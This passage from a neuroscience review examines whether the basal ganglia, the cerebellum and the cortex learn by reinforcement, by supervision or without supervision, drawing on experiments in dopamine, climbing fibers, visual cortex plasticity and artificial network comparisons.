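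The best-known reply came from an experiment that changed how well a cue predicted reward. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of cue and reward. Licking and dopamine responses to the original cue weakened when the extra rewards came without warning, but did not change when another cue signaled them. Qian and colleagues concluded that these results conflict with the backward-looking model.

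A critic can explain the weakening because its error depends on the change in value when the cue appears. If the cue is worth 0.8 and waiting between trials is worth 0.1, the cue produces an error of 0.7 (again with γ at 1). Unannounced rewards might raise the value of waiting to 0.4, which would reduce the error to 0.4. When a second cue announces the extra rewards, much of their value can be assigned to that cue, so waiting gains less value. This explanation depends on how the animal represents the time between trials. The commentary *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) describes the dopamine signal as an error relative to the animal's beliefs about its current state.

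*Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* reports conflicting evidence from the same kind of experiment. The experiment paired each of two cues with a different food and also delivered one of those foods without any cue. A causal model matched the resulting dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model did.

Two studies published in 2026 strengthened the backward-looking account. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and the other waited 600. A critic with a fixed learning rate should need about as many trials at either spacing, but the mice with short waits needed an average of 94 trials to learn and those with long waits needed 8.8. Dopamine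 responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials with short waits and 3.6 with long waits. Both groups needed roughly one and a half to two hours of training, even though the mice with long waits had about a tenth as many trials in that time.

Burke and colleagues show that the backward-looking model produces this proportional rule. A standard critic could match it if its learning rate rose with the time between rewards, but nothing in the usual theory makes the rate do so. The result is clearer evidence against the usual form of the critic than against prediction errors in general.

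Jeong and colleagues tested whether mice can truly forget a learned association. They taught mice that tones A and B were each followed by sugar water half the time, then stopped rewarding tone A. Mice that now heard only tone A stopped licking, but relearned within a few trials when the sugar returned. Other mice also heard tone B and kept getting sugar after it. These mice relearned tone A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. This fits the backward-looking model, in which each reward that arrives without tone A weakens the link from sugar back to A. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after each of tone B's rewards, the mice kept the memory of tone A and relearned it quickly.

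The main alternative explanation is that mice infer hidden contexts. If sugar still arrives after tone B, a mouse may conclude that the original context continues and overwrite its old memory of A instead of forming a separate one. To test this, Jeong and colleagues gave another group five daily sessions with the unrewarded tone A alone, then, on later days, sessions with only tone B and its rewards. If mice infer hidden contexts, they should already have stored the memory of A safely by then. But the later rewards still slowed relearning of A, which strongly favors the backward-looking account in this task.

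If that account is right in general, Doya's critic uses the wrong equation. But rewards would still trigger the learning and dopamine would still control it, so the broader claim that the basal ganglia learn from reward would still hold. These experiments also test only the part of reinforcement learning that involves predicting reward. The sugar arrived whether or not the mouse licked, so the mouse didn't have to discover which action earned it.

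### Dopamine as a learning rate

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, studied how dopamine affects the policy. They tracked the face and body movements of mice that were learning for the first time that a cue came before reward. The size of a mouse's dopamine responses to early rewards was related to how its behavior developed, but did not predict how strongly the cue came to evoke a value-like signal. Coddington and colleagues also changed dopamine by amounts calibrated to natural responses, and several effects contradicted value learning but matched a model in which dopamine sets the policy's learning rate.

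The two roles differ in a simple equation. If another signal e indicates how the behavior should change, and D is the dopamine response, the policy's connections could change by

Δw = η D e x

Doubling D doubles the step but doesn't change its direction. A reward prediction error also determines the direction, since a negative error makes the action just taken less likely. In Coddington and colleagues' model, the basal ganglia can still learn a policy from experience, but dopamine is only part of the teaching signal, and something else has to determine the direction.

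### An action error in the tail of the striatum

A different part of the striatum, the tail, receives a dopamine signal that hardly responds to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or high. Destroying the tail, or only the dopamine neurons that supply it, slowed learning and lowered the best performance the mice reached.

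A fluorescent sensor showed that dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse turned toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. Greenstreet and colleagues propose that this signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's habits predicted it. For the chosen action, the error is

1 − P(action | sound)

If a mouse goes left on half the trials with a low sound, each left turn produces an error of 0.5. Once it goes left 95% of the time, the error falls to 0.05. The recorded signal also shrank with practice, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning angle. It was smaller when the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the sound, and it grew when white noise replaced the familiar sound. It did not respond significantly to rewards larger or smaller than expected.

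Stimulating dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice gradually biased them toward repeating that choice when they heard the same kind of sound. Stimulating it when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and stimulation during the choice didn't change the choice on that trial. The dopamine therefore strengthened the association between sound and choice for later trials instead of directly triggering movement.

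An action error alone cannot teach a mouse which port gives a reward. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a learner with only this error kept repeating its initially random choices. A learner with only a reward prediction error mastered the task, and one with both errors mastered it faster. Reward first led the combined learner to the correct choices, and repetition then made them habitual. If mice learn the same way, the tail of the striatum should matter little at first. When the researchers briefly silenced neurons there during training, it consistently affected the mice's choices only after they chose correctly more than 65% of the time.

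The action error has the same form as the supervised rule's d − y, where the target d is the action that was taken. This part of the basal ganglia therefore seems to copy choices that a reward-driven part has already discovered. Doya had proposed that the cerebellum copies choices in this way when it stores reliable pairings of states and actions. In this account, the basal ganglia still learn from reward, but they also contain a second learner that is trained by the action error.

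Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats such as puffs of air and loud sounds, so the action error may not be the only signal there. Greenstreet and colleagues saw both kinds of response in the same mice, and suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

### Movement errors in climbing fibers

When a climbing fiber is active, the Purkinje cell it contacts fires a complex spike, a large burst that is easy to tell apart from the cell's ordinary simple spikes. Researchers can therefore monitor climbing fiber activity by recording complex spikes.

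The classic evidence comes from a reflex that keeps vision steady by turning the eyes in the opposite direction when the head turns. If the eyes turn too little or too much, the image slips across the retina. Recordings in rabbits in the 1970s showed that some climbing fibers fired more when the image slipped one way and less when it slipped the other. The signal therefore includes the direction of the error, as supervised learning requires.

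Eyeblink conditioning gives similar evidence. A tone comes shortly before a puff of air to the eye, and after many pairings the animal closes its eye before the puff. Climbing fibers respond to the puff, and their response can serve as the target for a prediction based on the tone. In 1986 Michael Mauk, Joseph Steinmetz and Richard Thompson replaced the puff with electrical stimulation of the inferior olive, where climbing fibers originate. Rabbits learned to respond to the tone with whichever movement the stimulation had produced.

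Shigeru Kitazawa and coworkers found that, as monkeys reached for a target, the same climbing fibers carried information about the target's position when it appeared, a predicted error during the reach, and the visible error at the end. The researchers then stimulated part of the red nucleus, a midbrain structure that sends input to the inferior olive, just after each reach. The monkeys' reaches drifted steadily in one direction, as though they were correcting errors that had not occurred. The stimulation came too late to disturb the reach it followed, so the drift is strong evidence that a directed error signal causes learning.

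Other findings fit this account less well. In some tasks climbing fibers keep responding after the animal has adapted, and in others they don't respond to errors. Simple spikes and behavior can also change without a matching change in complex spikes.

The learning mechanism is also disputed. In 2011, researchers reported that mice engineered to lack long-term depression, the weakening that Ito discovered, still learned eye movement and eyeblink tasks normally. In 2016, another team found that the same mice showed this depression under different laboratory conditions, so the 2011 result doesn't rule out long-term depression as the mechanism.

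### Reward signals in the cerebellum

Shogo Ohmae and Javier Medina recorded climbing fiber activity in mice during eyeblink conditioning and reported in 2015 that it resembled Schultz's dopamine signal. The fibers responded to an unexpected puff of air. After training, they responded less to the puff and more to the cue that predicted it. A temporal-difference error has this pattern. It is the general form of the reward prediction error, with any event in place of reward. Since the event here was a puff of air, the result shows that the cerebellum can receive a temporal-difference error, but not that it learns from reward.

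In 2017, Mark Wagner and coworkers found signals related to reward itself in the cerebellum. They imaged granule cells in mice that pushed a handle and then waited for sugar water. Some cells were active while the mice waited, some when the reward arrived, and others when it failed to arrive. But granule cells provide the input x in the learning rule, not the teaching signal. Their activity shows that the cerebellum has information about reward, which it could use as context for predicting something else.

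Two teams then reported reward signals in climbing fibers. William Heffley and Court Hull (2019) imaged them in the lateral cerebellum of mice learning that a visual cue predicted reward. Climbing fibers responded to the reward at first and to the cue after training. That year, Dimitar Kostadinov and coworkers used imaging and electrodes to record from Purkinje cells in mice that moved a visual object to earn a reward. Climbing fibers signaled expected, delivered and missing rewards. Reward delivery activated some narrow strips of the cerebellum and suppressed others, and responses to predictable rewards shrank with learning.

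These signals could have several meanings, which differ in how firing should change after good and bad surprises.

| Possible signal | Better than expected | Worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | Firing rises | Firing falls |
| Surprise of either kind | Firing rises | Firing rises |
| Reward prediction error with its sign reversed | Firing falls | Firing rises |

Dopamine neurons mostly fit the first row, while climbing fibers in several mouse studies fit the second. The third row would best suit the known plasticity of the cerebellum. Climbing fibers weaken active connections, so a signal that rises after a bad outcome would weaken the connections that contributed to it.

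Experiments in monkeys tested whether the cerebellum is necessary for learning from reward. Sendhilnathan, Bostan and colleagues (2024), in *A cerebro-cerebellar network for learning visuomotor associations*, taught two monkeys which of two unfamiliar symbols meant releasing a bar with the left hand and which meant the right. When a drug inactivated Crus I and Crus II, two regions in the rear and side of the cerebellum, the monkeys scored about 65% at the stage of learning where they normally scored about 100%. They still performed nearly perfectly with familiar symbols, and their hand movements didn't change. Inactivating a more forward region disturbed their leg or eye movements but not their learning.

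Unlike in the patient studies, noisy movement can't explain the deficit here. In earlier recordings, Sendhilnathan and colleagues found that about half of the relevant Purkinje cells fired more simple spikes after a reward and half fired more after a failure. The difference between the two groups formed an error signal that faded as the monkeys learned. The complex spikes predicted the start of a trial and the chance of failure, but did not signal the error on each trial. The lateral cerebellum therefore contributes to learning from reward, but contrary to the classic theory, climbing fibers don't seem to supply the error in this task.

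The task also can't cleanly separate the two learning rules. Because there are only two possible responses and the feedback is consistent, the monkey can infer from a missing reward that the other response was correct. A teacher who named the correct hand would give it the same information.

### Six thousand Purkinje cells in a listening task

*Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs integrate modular reinforcement learning* (Hoang, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to connect climbing fibers to reinforcement learning. It reanalyzes imaging data from 6,445 Purkinje cells in Crus II of 17 mice. Licking within a second of a "Go" tone brought the mice a liquid reward, and licking after a "No-go" tone brought a 4.5-second timeout. The mice had previously received rewards for licking after both tones, so they mainly had to learn not to lick after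 the No-go tone.

Hoang and colleagues fitted a reinforcement learning model to each mouse's choices, over 26,517 trials in all. The model stores a value Q for each action after each tone and updates it using

δ = R − Q

Q(new) = Q + αδ

Here α is the learning rate. R is 1 for a correct lick, negative for a lick after the No-go tone (−0.84 on average in the fitted model), and 0 when the mouse doesn't lick. Before training, the average value of licking was 0.12 for the Go tone and 0.24 for the No-go tone. With these averages, an early correct lick produces an error of 1 − 0.12, or +0.88, and an early wrong lick produces −0.84 − 0.24, or −1.08. Both errors approach zero as the mouse learns. The model explained an average of 87% of the variation between sessions in responses to the Go tone and 61% for the No-go tone.

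The researchers then broke the climbing fiber activity into four components. Each component has a time course, a weight for every cell and a weight for every type of trial. Together, the components explained more than half of the variation in the cells' average responses. One component was active mainly when mice licked correctly after the Go tone, and another mainly when they licked incorrectly after the No-go tone.

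The No-go component behaved like a reward prediction error with its sign reversed. It was strong early in training, when wrong licks produced large negative errors, and weakened as those errors shrank. The Go component is harder to interpret. Across all trials, its activity rose with the prediction error (a slope of +0.35). Among correct licks alone, the slope was negative (−0.65), because its activity grew while the positive error shrank. Hoang and colleagues base their interpretation on the result for correct licks.

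However, R is the same for every correct lick, so δ equals 1 − Q. Among any one mouse's correct licks, activity that falls as the error rises must therefore also rise with Q, the value of licking. The same is true among wrong licks, where the error is a fixed penalty minus Q. Within each type of trial, both components could represent expected reward instead of a reversed error. Their timing adds to this doubt, because both were active mainly in the first half second after the tone, while the first drop of reward arrived 0.66 seconds after the tone on average. Because of this early activity, Hoang and colleagues call the error "predictive" and suggest that circuits linking the cerebellum with other structures calculate it in advance.

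They don't argue that the cerebellum performs all of reinforcement learning. They found no convincing sign in Crus II of the temporal-difference error that trains a critic, and propose that the critic is elsewhere. Groups of Purkinje cells would serve as actors, each handling one tone. Their connections would change by approximately

Δw = −α (C − C̄) x

where C is the climbing fiber's activity, C̄ is a threshold and x is the input from a parallel fiber. Activity above the threshold weakens active connections, and activity below it strengthens them.

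Hoang and colleagues built this rule into a simulated cerebellum of 5,000 spiking neurons, with one group of Purkinje cells for each tone. Over 500 trials, the simulated licking rate rose from 3.7 to 4.2 licks per second after the Go tone and fell from 2.9 to 1.1 after the No-go tone. Climbing fiber activity rose in the Go group and fell in the No-go group, as it had in the mice. The researchers aimed for a qualitative match and didn't fit the network closely to the recordings.

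Some of the result came from the simulation's assumptions. The simulation used a higher threshold for the Go group, so that group's connections grew stronger even as its climbing fibers became more active. The network also learned from the difference between its lick rate and a target, which was six licks per second for Go and zero for No-go. Supervised learning needs a correct answer like this target, which a reward doesn't supply. The simulation shows how the cerebellum could use an error derived from reward, but not how the brain would derive that error when many actions are possible.

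Hoang and colleagues note that they didn't follow the same cells throughout learning and that their account needs causal tests.

### One learning rule or several

These findings allow at least three views of the cerebellum. On one view, it does reinforcement learning. Climbing fibers can carry temporal-difference errors, and inactivating Crus I and II impairs learning from reward. But the standard algorithm predicts that the climbing fiber response will move gradually backward from the event to its cue over many trials, and researchers have not seen this. In several studies, the fibers also fire more after both good and bad surprises, so the increase does not indicate whether an actor should make an action more or less likely.

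Another view is that the cerebellum still learns by supervision, and that reward is one of the things it learns to predict. A temporal-difference error trains a prediction, whether of a puff of air or a drop of juice, and it contributes to learning to act only when it also changes the tendency to repeat the chosen action. This view fits Doya's predictive design well, because an agent that tests imagined actions must predict the immediate reward, R(x, u), as well as the next state. It could also explain why patients with cerebellar damage can learn simple choices from reward but have abnormal brain responses to surprising wins. It does not as easily explain evidence that climbing fibers signal reward differently in different parts of the cerebellum.

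The remaining possibility is that cerebellar regions differ. Sendhilnathan and colleagues could impair learning by intervening in the rear of the cerebellum but not in a region farther forward, and Kostadinov's team found opposite reward responses in neighboring strips. But the boundaries are not sharp, since in Hoang and colleagues' data each zone and even single Purkinje cells contributed to several components. Regions could also follow the same rule and still show different signals because they receive different inputs.

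In February 2026 an international panel of cerebellum researchers published a consensus statement rejecting the older views that the cerebellum is independent of the basal ganglia and that it is specialized exclusively for supervised learning. The panel did not agree that the cerebellum mainly does reinforcement learning. It called for a new general model to explain how a nearly uniform circuit can serve movement, thought, emotion and bodily regulation.

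The panel's members offered several starting points for such a model. Some proposed that the whole cerebellar cortex makes predictions and that the surrounding connections determine how the brain uses them. Another proposal is based on how climbing fibers change the input to Purkinje cells. Climbing fibers weaken the direct excitation from parallel fibers and strengthen a pathway that inhibits Purkinje cells. Both changes reduce the Purkinje cells' inhibition of the cerebellum's output neurons, which strengthens the output. This stronger output might support a correction in one task and a rewarded response in another.

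The panel also identified three gaps in the research. Researchers don't know where the brain calculates the reward prediction errors that reach climbing fibers, although the pathways that could carry reward information to the cerebellum are becoming clearer. They have little direct evidence that the cerebellum's output represents predicted reward. Above all, few have changed reward-related climbing fiber signals to see whether the animal learns something different, as Kitazawa's team did with the signals for reaching errors.

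## Whether the cerebral cortex learns without a teacher

Researchers can record and change the activity of dopamine neurons and climbing fibers, but unsupervised learning has no separate teaching signal to record. This is one reason why Doya's assignment of unsupervised learning to the cerebral cortex is the least tested of his three. If the cortex learns only from the structure of its input, its codes should change when an animal repeatedly sees or hears something, even if the stimulus has no bearing on reward or a task. The codes should change little if only the reward or the task changes and the input stays the same.

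### Swapping objects during an eye movement

An object casts a different image on the retina every time the eyes move. Yet neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognizing objects, continue to respond more strongly to one object than another across many positions and sizes. The brain might learn this tolerance from timing, since images that arrive a fraction of a second apart usually show the same object.

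Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, tested this idea by breaking the usual pattern. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* describes the procedure and reports a later simulation of the experiment. A monkey watched a blank screen until an object appeared above or below the center of its gaze, then moved its eyes to the object. At one of the two positions, but not the other, the computer replaced the object with a different one during the eye movement.

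Neurons that had responded more strongly to one object than to the other showed a smaller difference at the swap position, and in some the difference reversed. The change was significant in single neurons after one hour and grew with more exposure.

Reward gave these neurons no information about which images to treat as equivalent, and Li and DiCarlo (2012), in *Neuronal Learning of Invariant Object Representation in the Ventral Visual Stream*, found that it wasn't necessary for the learning to happen either. The neurons learned at the same rate whether rewards were large or small and whether or not they coincided with the images, even when the monkey's task did not involve the objects. This learning also seems to affect behavior. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, used a model of the change in single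 neurons to predict how similar exposure alters people's ability to recognize objects.

### Mice that learned for water and mice that only looked

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, compared exposure without reward to reward training. Mice ran through virtual corridors whose walls showed natural textures, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in the other. One group was thirsty and could get water in one of the corridors. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation only in the rewarded corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods without any reward, and a third saw only striped walls.

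The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once across many visual areas. For each neuron they calculated a selectivity index, d′, the difference between its average responses in the two corridors relative to how much its responses varied from trial to trial. They counted a neuron as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

| Part of the visual cortex | Rewarded mice | Mice with exposure only |
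|---|---|---|
| Medial areas | Many more selective neurons | Many more selective neurons |
| Primary visual cortex | Little change overall | Little change overall |
| Lateral areas | No change | No change |
| Anterior areas | Changed, with a reward-prediction signal | No such change |

Mice that had seen only stripes did not show the medial change, so experience of running in virtual reality can't explain it.

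The researchers made the discrimination harder by introducing a second leaf pattern that never brought water. The rewarded mice licked in response to it at first, since it looked like the pattern they knew, but stopped after about a week of training. By then their cortical codes for the two leaf patterns had become more distinct, most strongly in the medial areas. The same change appeared in the unrewarded mice, for which neither pattern had any consequences, although neuroscientists would normally attribute such a change to the task.

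In the anterior areas, by contrast, some neurons in rewarded mice became active in the water corridor seconds before the first lick and fell silent when the water arrived. When the second leaf pattern was new, these neurons were more active on trials in which the mouse licked, which suggests that they tracked its expectation of reward. After the mice had learned that this pattern brought no water, its corridor no longer evoked the signal. Part of the visual cortex therefore has information about reward, but the recordings don't show whether it computes this information itself or receives it from the striatum or another structure.

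Zhong and colleagues then tested whether exposure helps mice learn a task. Eleven mice spent ten days running past natural textures without reward, seven ran past stripes, and five had no such experience. All then learned to lick for water in one of two textured corridors. On the first day they had to lick for water, only the mice that had already seen the textures could tell the corridors apart. After five days of training all three groups did well, so exposure affected the speed of learning more than its final level. The same seems to hold for hearing. *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* reports that mice learned to sort sounds faster after hearing them passively, whether the passive sessions came before training or between training sessions.

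These results are good evidence that much of the change in visual cortex during training doesn't need reward. But the first comparison of selectivity involved only four rewarded mice and nine exposed ones, so a modest effect of reward in the medial areas could have gone unnoticed. The idea that the medial changes caused the faster learning is also an inference, because nobody blocked those changes. And the exposed mice may still have had a teaching signal without water, since novelty alone can release chemical messengers that affect plasticity.

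### Comparing artificial networks with the cortex

Researchers have also approached the question from the other side, by training artificial networks in different ways and checking which ones end up with codes like those of the cortex. The usual method shows the same images to an animal and a network. It then tries to predict each recorded neuron from the network's units:

predicted response = b + Σ wⱼ fⱼ

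Here fⱼ is the activity of unit j in one layer of the network. Linear regression on some of the images finds the weights wⱼ and the constant b that best fit the neuron's responses, and the model is scored on images held out of the regression. A neuron responds a little differently each time an image appears, so no model can predict all the variance in its responses. Researchers therefore divide the variance the model predicts by the variance that repeats from one showing to the next. If 80% of a neuron's variance is repeatable and the model predicts 40% of the total, the model's score is 50%.

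Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys while showing them 5,760 images of objects. They tested thousands of networks, and those that were better at sorting objects into categories also predicted the neural responses better. They chose the best network for its categorization, without fitting it to neural data during the search, and it predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance, nearly twice as much as earlier models. A hypothetical model given the exact category of every object predicted the responses less well, so the network had captured more than the categories.

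That success seemed to favor supervised learning. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared 37 models with recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. They used a different score, which tabulates how dissimilar the responses to each pair of images are, then compares the model's table with the cortex's. But infants don't receive millions of labels, so supervised networks were never a plausible account of how the cortex develops.

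By 2021, better methods had nearly removed the difference. Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, found that networks trained without labels predicted neurons' responses in several visual areas at least as well as the best supervised networks. The successful networks used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar codes to altered versions of one image, such as a crop or a color change, and different codes to different images. Networks trained on video from cameras worn by young children also developed brain-like codes, although *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* describes their match to the brain as somewhat weaker.

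The kind of unsupervised learning mattered. In the same paper, contrastive networks beat those that Zhuang and colleagues trained to reconstruct their input, predict the next frame of a video or add color to gray images. Doya's example of cortical learning, sparse coding, also works by reconstruction. The comparison therefore supports learning without labels more than the particular rule he had in mind.

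*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* later extended the result to mice, finding that a contrastive network best matches their visual cortex. It also found that a network's skill at naming objects doesn't predict how well it matches the cortex in mice, though it does in primates. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* also extended the result. It found that units preferring faces, bodies, scenes or written words, like patches of the human visual cortex, emerged in a network trained without category labels or any machinery specific to those categories.

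### Similar codes from different rules

A good match shows that a training goal can produce a code like the one in the cortex, but not that the cortex has that goal, because quite different goals can lead to the same code. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compared networks of many designs with the human visual cortex and found that, after training and fitting, they all predicted it well. Trained networks explained 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones.

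The fitting step hides some of the remaining differences. Suppose one network has two units with activities a and b, and another has two units with activities a + b and a − b. If a neuron's response is 3a + b, regression finds weights of 3 and 1 for the first network and 2 and 1 for the second, since 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b. Both networks predict the neuron perfectly, although their units respond to different things.

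A network's goal is also different from the rule that changes each of its connections. Yamins and colleagues drew the connection strengths of their candidate networks at random from set ranges, then searched for the ranges and layouts that gave the best categorization. That resembles evolution more than a lifetime of supervised learning. Zhuang's unlabeled networks learned by backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training deep networks, which works backward from the final error to calculate a separate correction for every connection. This required no labels, but it did require a detailed error signal at every layer, which a simple Hebbian rule lacks. The matches are therefore evidence about where the targets come from, but almost none about how cortical connections change.

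### When attention and reward change the map

Some experiments contradict the strict prediction that cortical codes ignore the task. In 2006 Daniel Polley and coworkers trained two groups of rats with the same tones, which varied in pitch and loudness. The auditory cortex's map of pitch changed in rats that had to attend to pitch, and its responses to loudness changed in rats that had to attend to loudness. In 2001 Shaowen Bao and coworkers had found that stimulating dopamine neurons whenever a certain tone sounded enlarged the cortical area that responds to that tone.

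The cortex could produce these results without learning a policy from reward. Attention changes how strongly cortical cells respond, so a Hebbian rule applied to the altered activity would produce different codes in the two groups of rats. Dopamine could similarly act as a gate g on an otherwise unsupervised rule, Δw = η g y x, making the cortex learn more from important moments. Reward would then influence which inputs the cortex encodes best without specifying the right response to any of them. But this is a weaker claim than Doya's, and it doesn't explain why reward made no difference in Li and DiCarlo's monkeys.

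### A separate signal for each neuron

A more serious challenge comes from signals that differ from neuron to neuron according to what each one should do. To look for them, researchers have to know how each neuron contributes to success, which is impossible for ordinary behavior. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, therefore designed a task in which they set the neurons' contributions themselves. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain's midline. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen toward a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse earned a reward when the pattern reached the target. Nature published the final version in February 2026, as MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports.

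Six mice learned the task, mostly by quieting the second group. Meanwhile the researchers measured activity in each neuron's cell body and in its distant dendrites, the branches where feedback from other areas arrives. The two usually rise together, so the team fitted a line to their relation and examined what was left over:

residual = dendrite signal − (a + b × cell body signal)

If the line predicts a dendrite signal of 1.0 and the measured signal is 1.3, the residual is +0.3, which suggests extra input to the dendrites. A signal broadcast to all neurons, as dopamine roughly is, should shift both groups' residuals in the same direction, but they moved in opposite directions in all six mice.

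| Neurons | Pattern turning toward the target | Pattern turning away |
|---|---|---|
| Group that turns it toward the target | Dendrites relatively strong | Dendrites relatively weak |
| Group that turns it away | Dendrites relatively weak | Dendrites relatively strong |

When the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on these dendrites, the opposite signals disappeared and the mice learned poorly. This looks more like supervised learning than either alternative, because each neuron receives information about the direction in which it should change. The signals also occurred close to the medial region that Zhong and colleagues studied, which includes part of the retrosplenial cortex. The same stretch of cortex may therefore change through exposure in one situation and through task errors in another.

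The signals were weak, however. From the residuals of all recorded neurons, a computer could predict whether a trial would succeed with 57% accuracy, against 50% by chance. The signals also followed the change in the error, whereas classical backpropagation sends the error itself. Activating the inhibitory cells made the neurons less active overall, and this general reduction may explain why the mice learned poorly. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the dendritic activity is unknown, and that it might help control the neurons from moment to moment instead of changing their connections.

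### Reinforcement learning inside the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, may even run a reinforcement learning procedure of its own. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, based this proposal on recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back to one another. The activity h at each step depends on the previous activity and the newest input z, which includes the last action and reward:

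h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U z(t))

The function f limits the activity, and W and U are tables of connection strengths. A signal like dopamine changes W and U slowly, over many related tasks, until the network's activity tracks which actions have been leading to reward. The network can then learn a new task with W and U fixed, because h changes after every reward.

One of the team's six simulations copied an experiment from the 1940s in which Harry Harlow offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. Each pair appeared six times before a new pair replaced it. A learner that knows the food stays with the same object guesses on the first trial and is right on the other five, averaging 5.5 out of 6. The monkeys came to follow this strategy, and so did the network, even with images it had never seen and with its connections frozen.

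Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested the idea in mice. The mice chose between two water spouts, one of which was more likely to hold a reward, and the better side switched without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks, the mice became better at following the switches. For three seconds after each choice, the researchers used light to block a molecule needed to strengthen connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, the lower part of the prefrontal cortex. Over 30 daily sessions, mice with the block improved more slowly than the control group. Expert mice could still adjust to recent rewards under the same block, but not when the researchers silenced the area. As the theory predicts, the slow learning needed changes in cortical connections, while the fast learning needed only cortical activity.

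This is the clearest evidence that learning from reward depends on plasticity in the cortex as well as the striatum, but it doesn't establish what directs the cortical plasticity. The orbitofrontal cortex might learn a better code for the recent history of choices and outcomes without any reward signal, and the striatum might then use that code. The basal ganglia also still have a role in reinforcement learning under the theory, because its simulated network represents the prefrontal cortex together with the parts of the striatum and thalamus that form loops with it.

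### If the cortex learns by predicting

Another view is that the cortex learns by predicting its next input, which would make its learning self-supervised. The exposure experiments fit this view as well as they fit Doya's. The swap experiment fits it especially well because it changed only which image followed which.

The simulation of that experiment combined two tendencies in one learning rule. The predictive part makes a neuron respond similarly to inputs that follow one another, which reduces the average of

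(y(t) − y(t−1))²

where y is the neuron's response. Suppose a neuron responds to a dog with 10 and to a boat with 4. If a dog above the center of gaze keeps turning into a boat at the center, the squared difference is 36, and the rule shrinks it by making the two responses more alike. The neuron's preference for the dog at that position fades, as it did in the monkeys. A neuron that gave the same response to everything would also satisfy the predictive part, so a Hebbian part keeps the responses varied. The encoders in LeCun's design need a similar safeguard.

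There is other evidence for prediction in the cortex. Zhong and colleagues mention earlier work in which the mouse visual cortex responded in anticipation of the next image in a familiar sequence. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* found that, in a task whose rewards did not follow a simple running average, prefrontal activity came to combine recent rewards with knowledge of the task's rules, a kind of internal model. Next-frame networks did relatively poorly, which is evidence against the idea that the visual cortex predicts every detail of an image. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the cortex predicts the next internal code, as the simulated rule does.

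If this view is right, Doya's boundary between cortex and cerebellum moves, and the cortex holds both the representation and a large part of the world model, much as System A does in the proposal of Dupoux and colleagues. But the rule in the simulation lacks the action input that a full world model has. The cerebellum could specialize in predicting the results of movements quickly and with precise timing. Therrien and colleagues' patients kept almost none of what they learned from visible errors, even though most of their cortex was intact, which supports at least this narrower role. It is harder to say whether the role extends beyond movement. Tsay and colleagues' patients were slow to work out where to aim, which suggests that the cortex also relies on the cerebellum when a person imagines an action they have not yet tried.

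## Connections between the three structures and simulations of their joint work

Tracing studies, reviewed in *The basal ganglia and the cerebellum* (Bostan and Strick, 2018), have overturned the view that the cerebellum and the basal ganglia interact only through the cortex. Doya's 1999 scheme routed all signals from the cerebellum to the basal ganglia through the cortex, which fit the anatomy known at the time. Both structures influence many of the same cortical areas, but through different parts of the thalamus, so their signals seemed to meet only in the cortex.

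### Tracing a circuit backward

The rabies virus crosses synapses, the contacts between neurons, in only one direction, from a neuron to the neurons that send it signals. After researchers inject the virus at one site, it first infects the neurons that project directly to that site, then the neurons that project to those, and so on. The time they wait after the injection determines how many steps back they can trace.

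Hoshi and coworkers injected the virus into the putamen, a part of the striatum, in macaque monkeys. After two steps it had reached the cerebellar nuclei, mainly the dentate nucleus. These nuclei are clusters of cells that carry the cerebellum's output. According to *The Cortico-Basal Ganglia-Cerebellar Network*, the relay between the cerebellar nuclei and the putamen was in the thalamus. The timing rules out a route through the cortex, which would have taken at least one more step.

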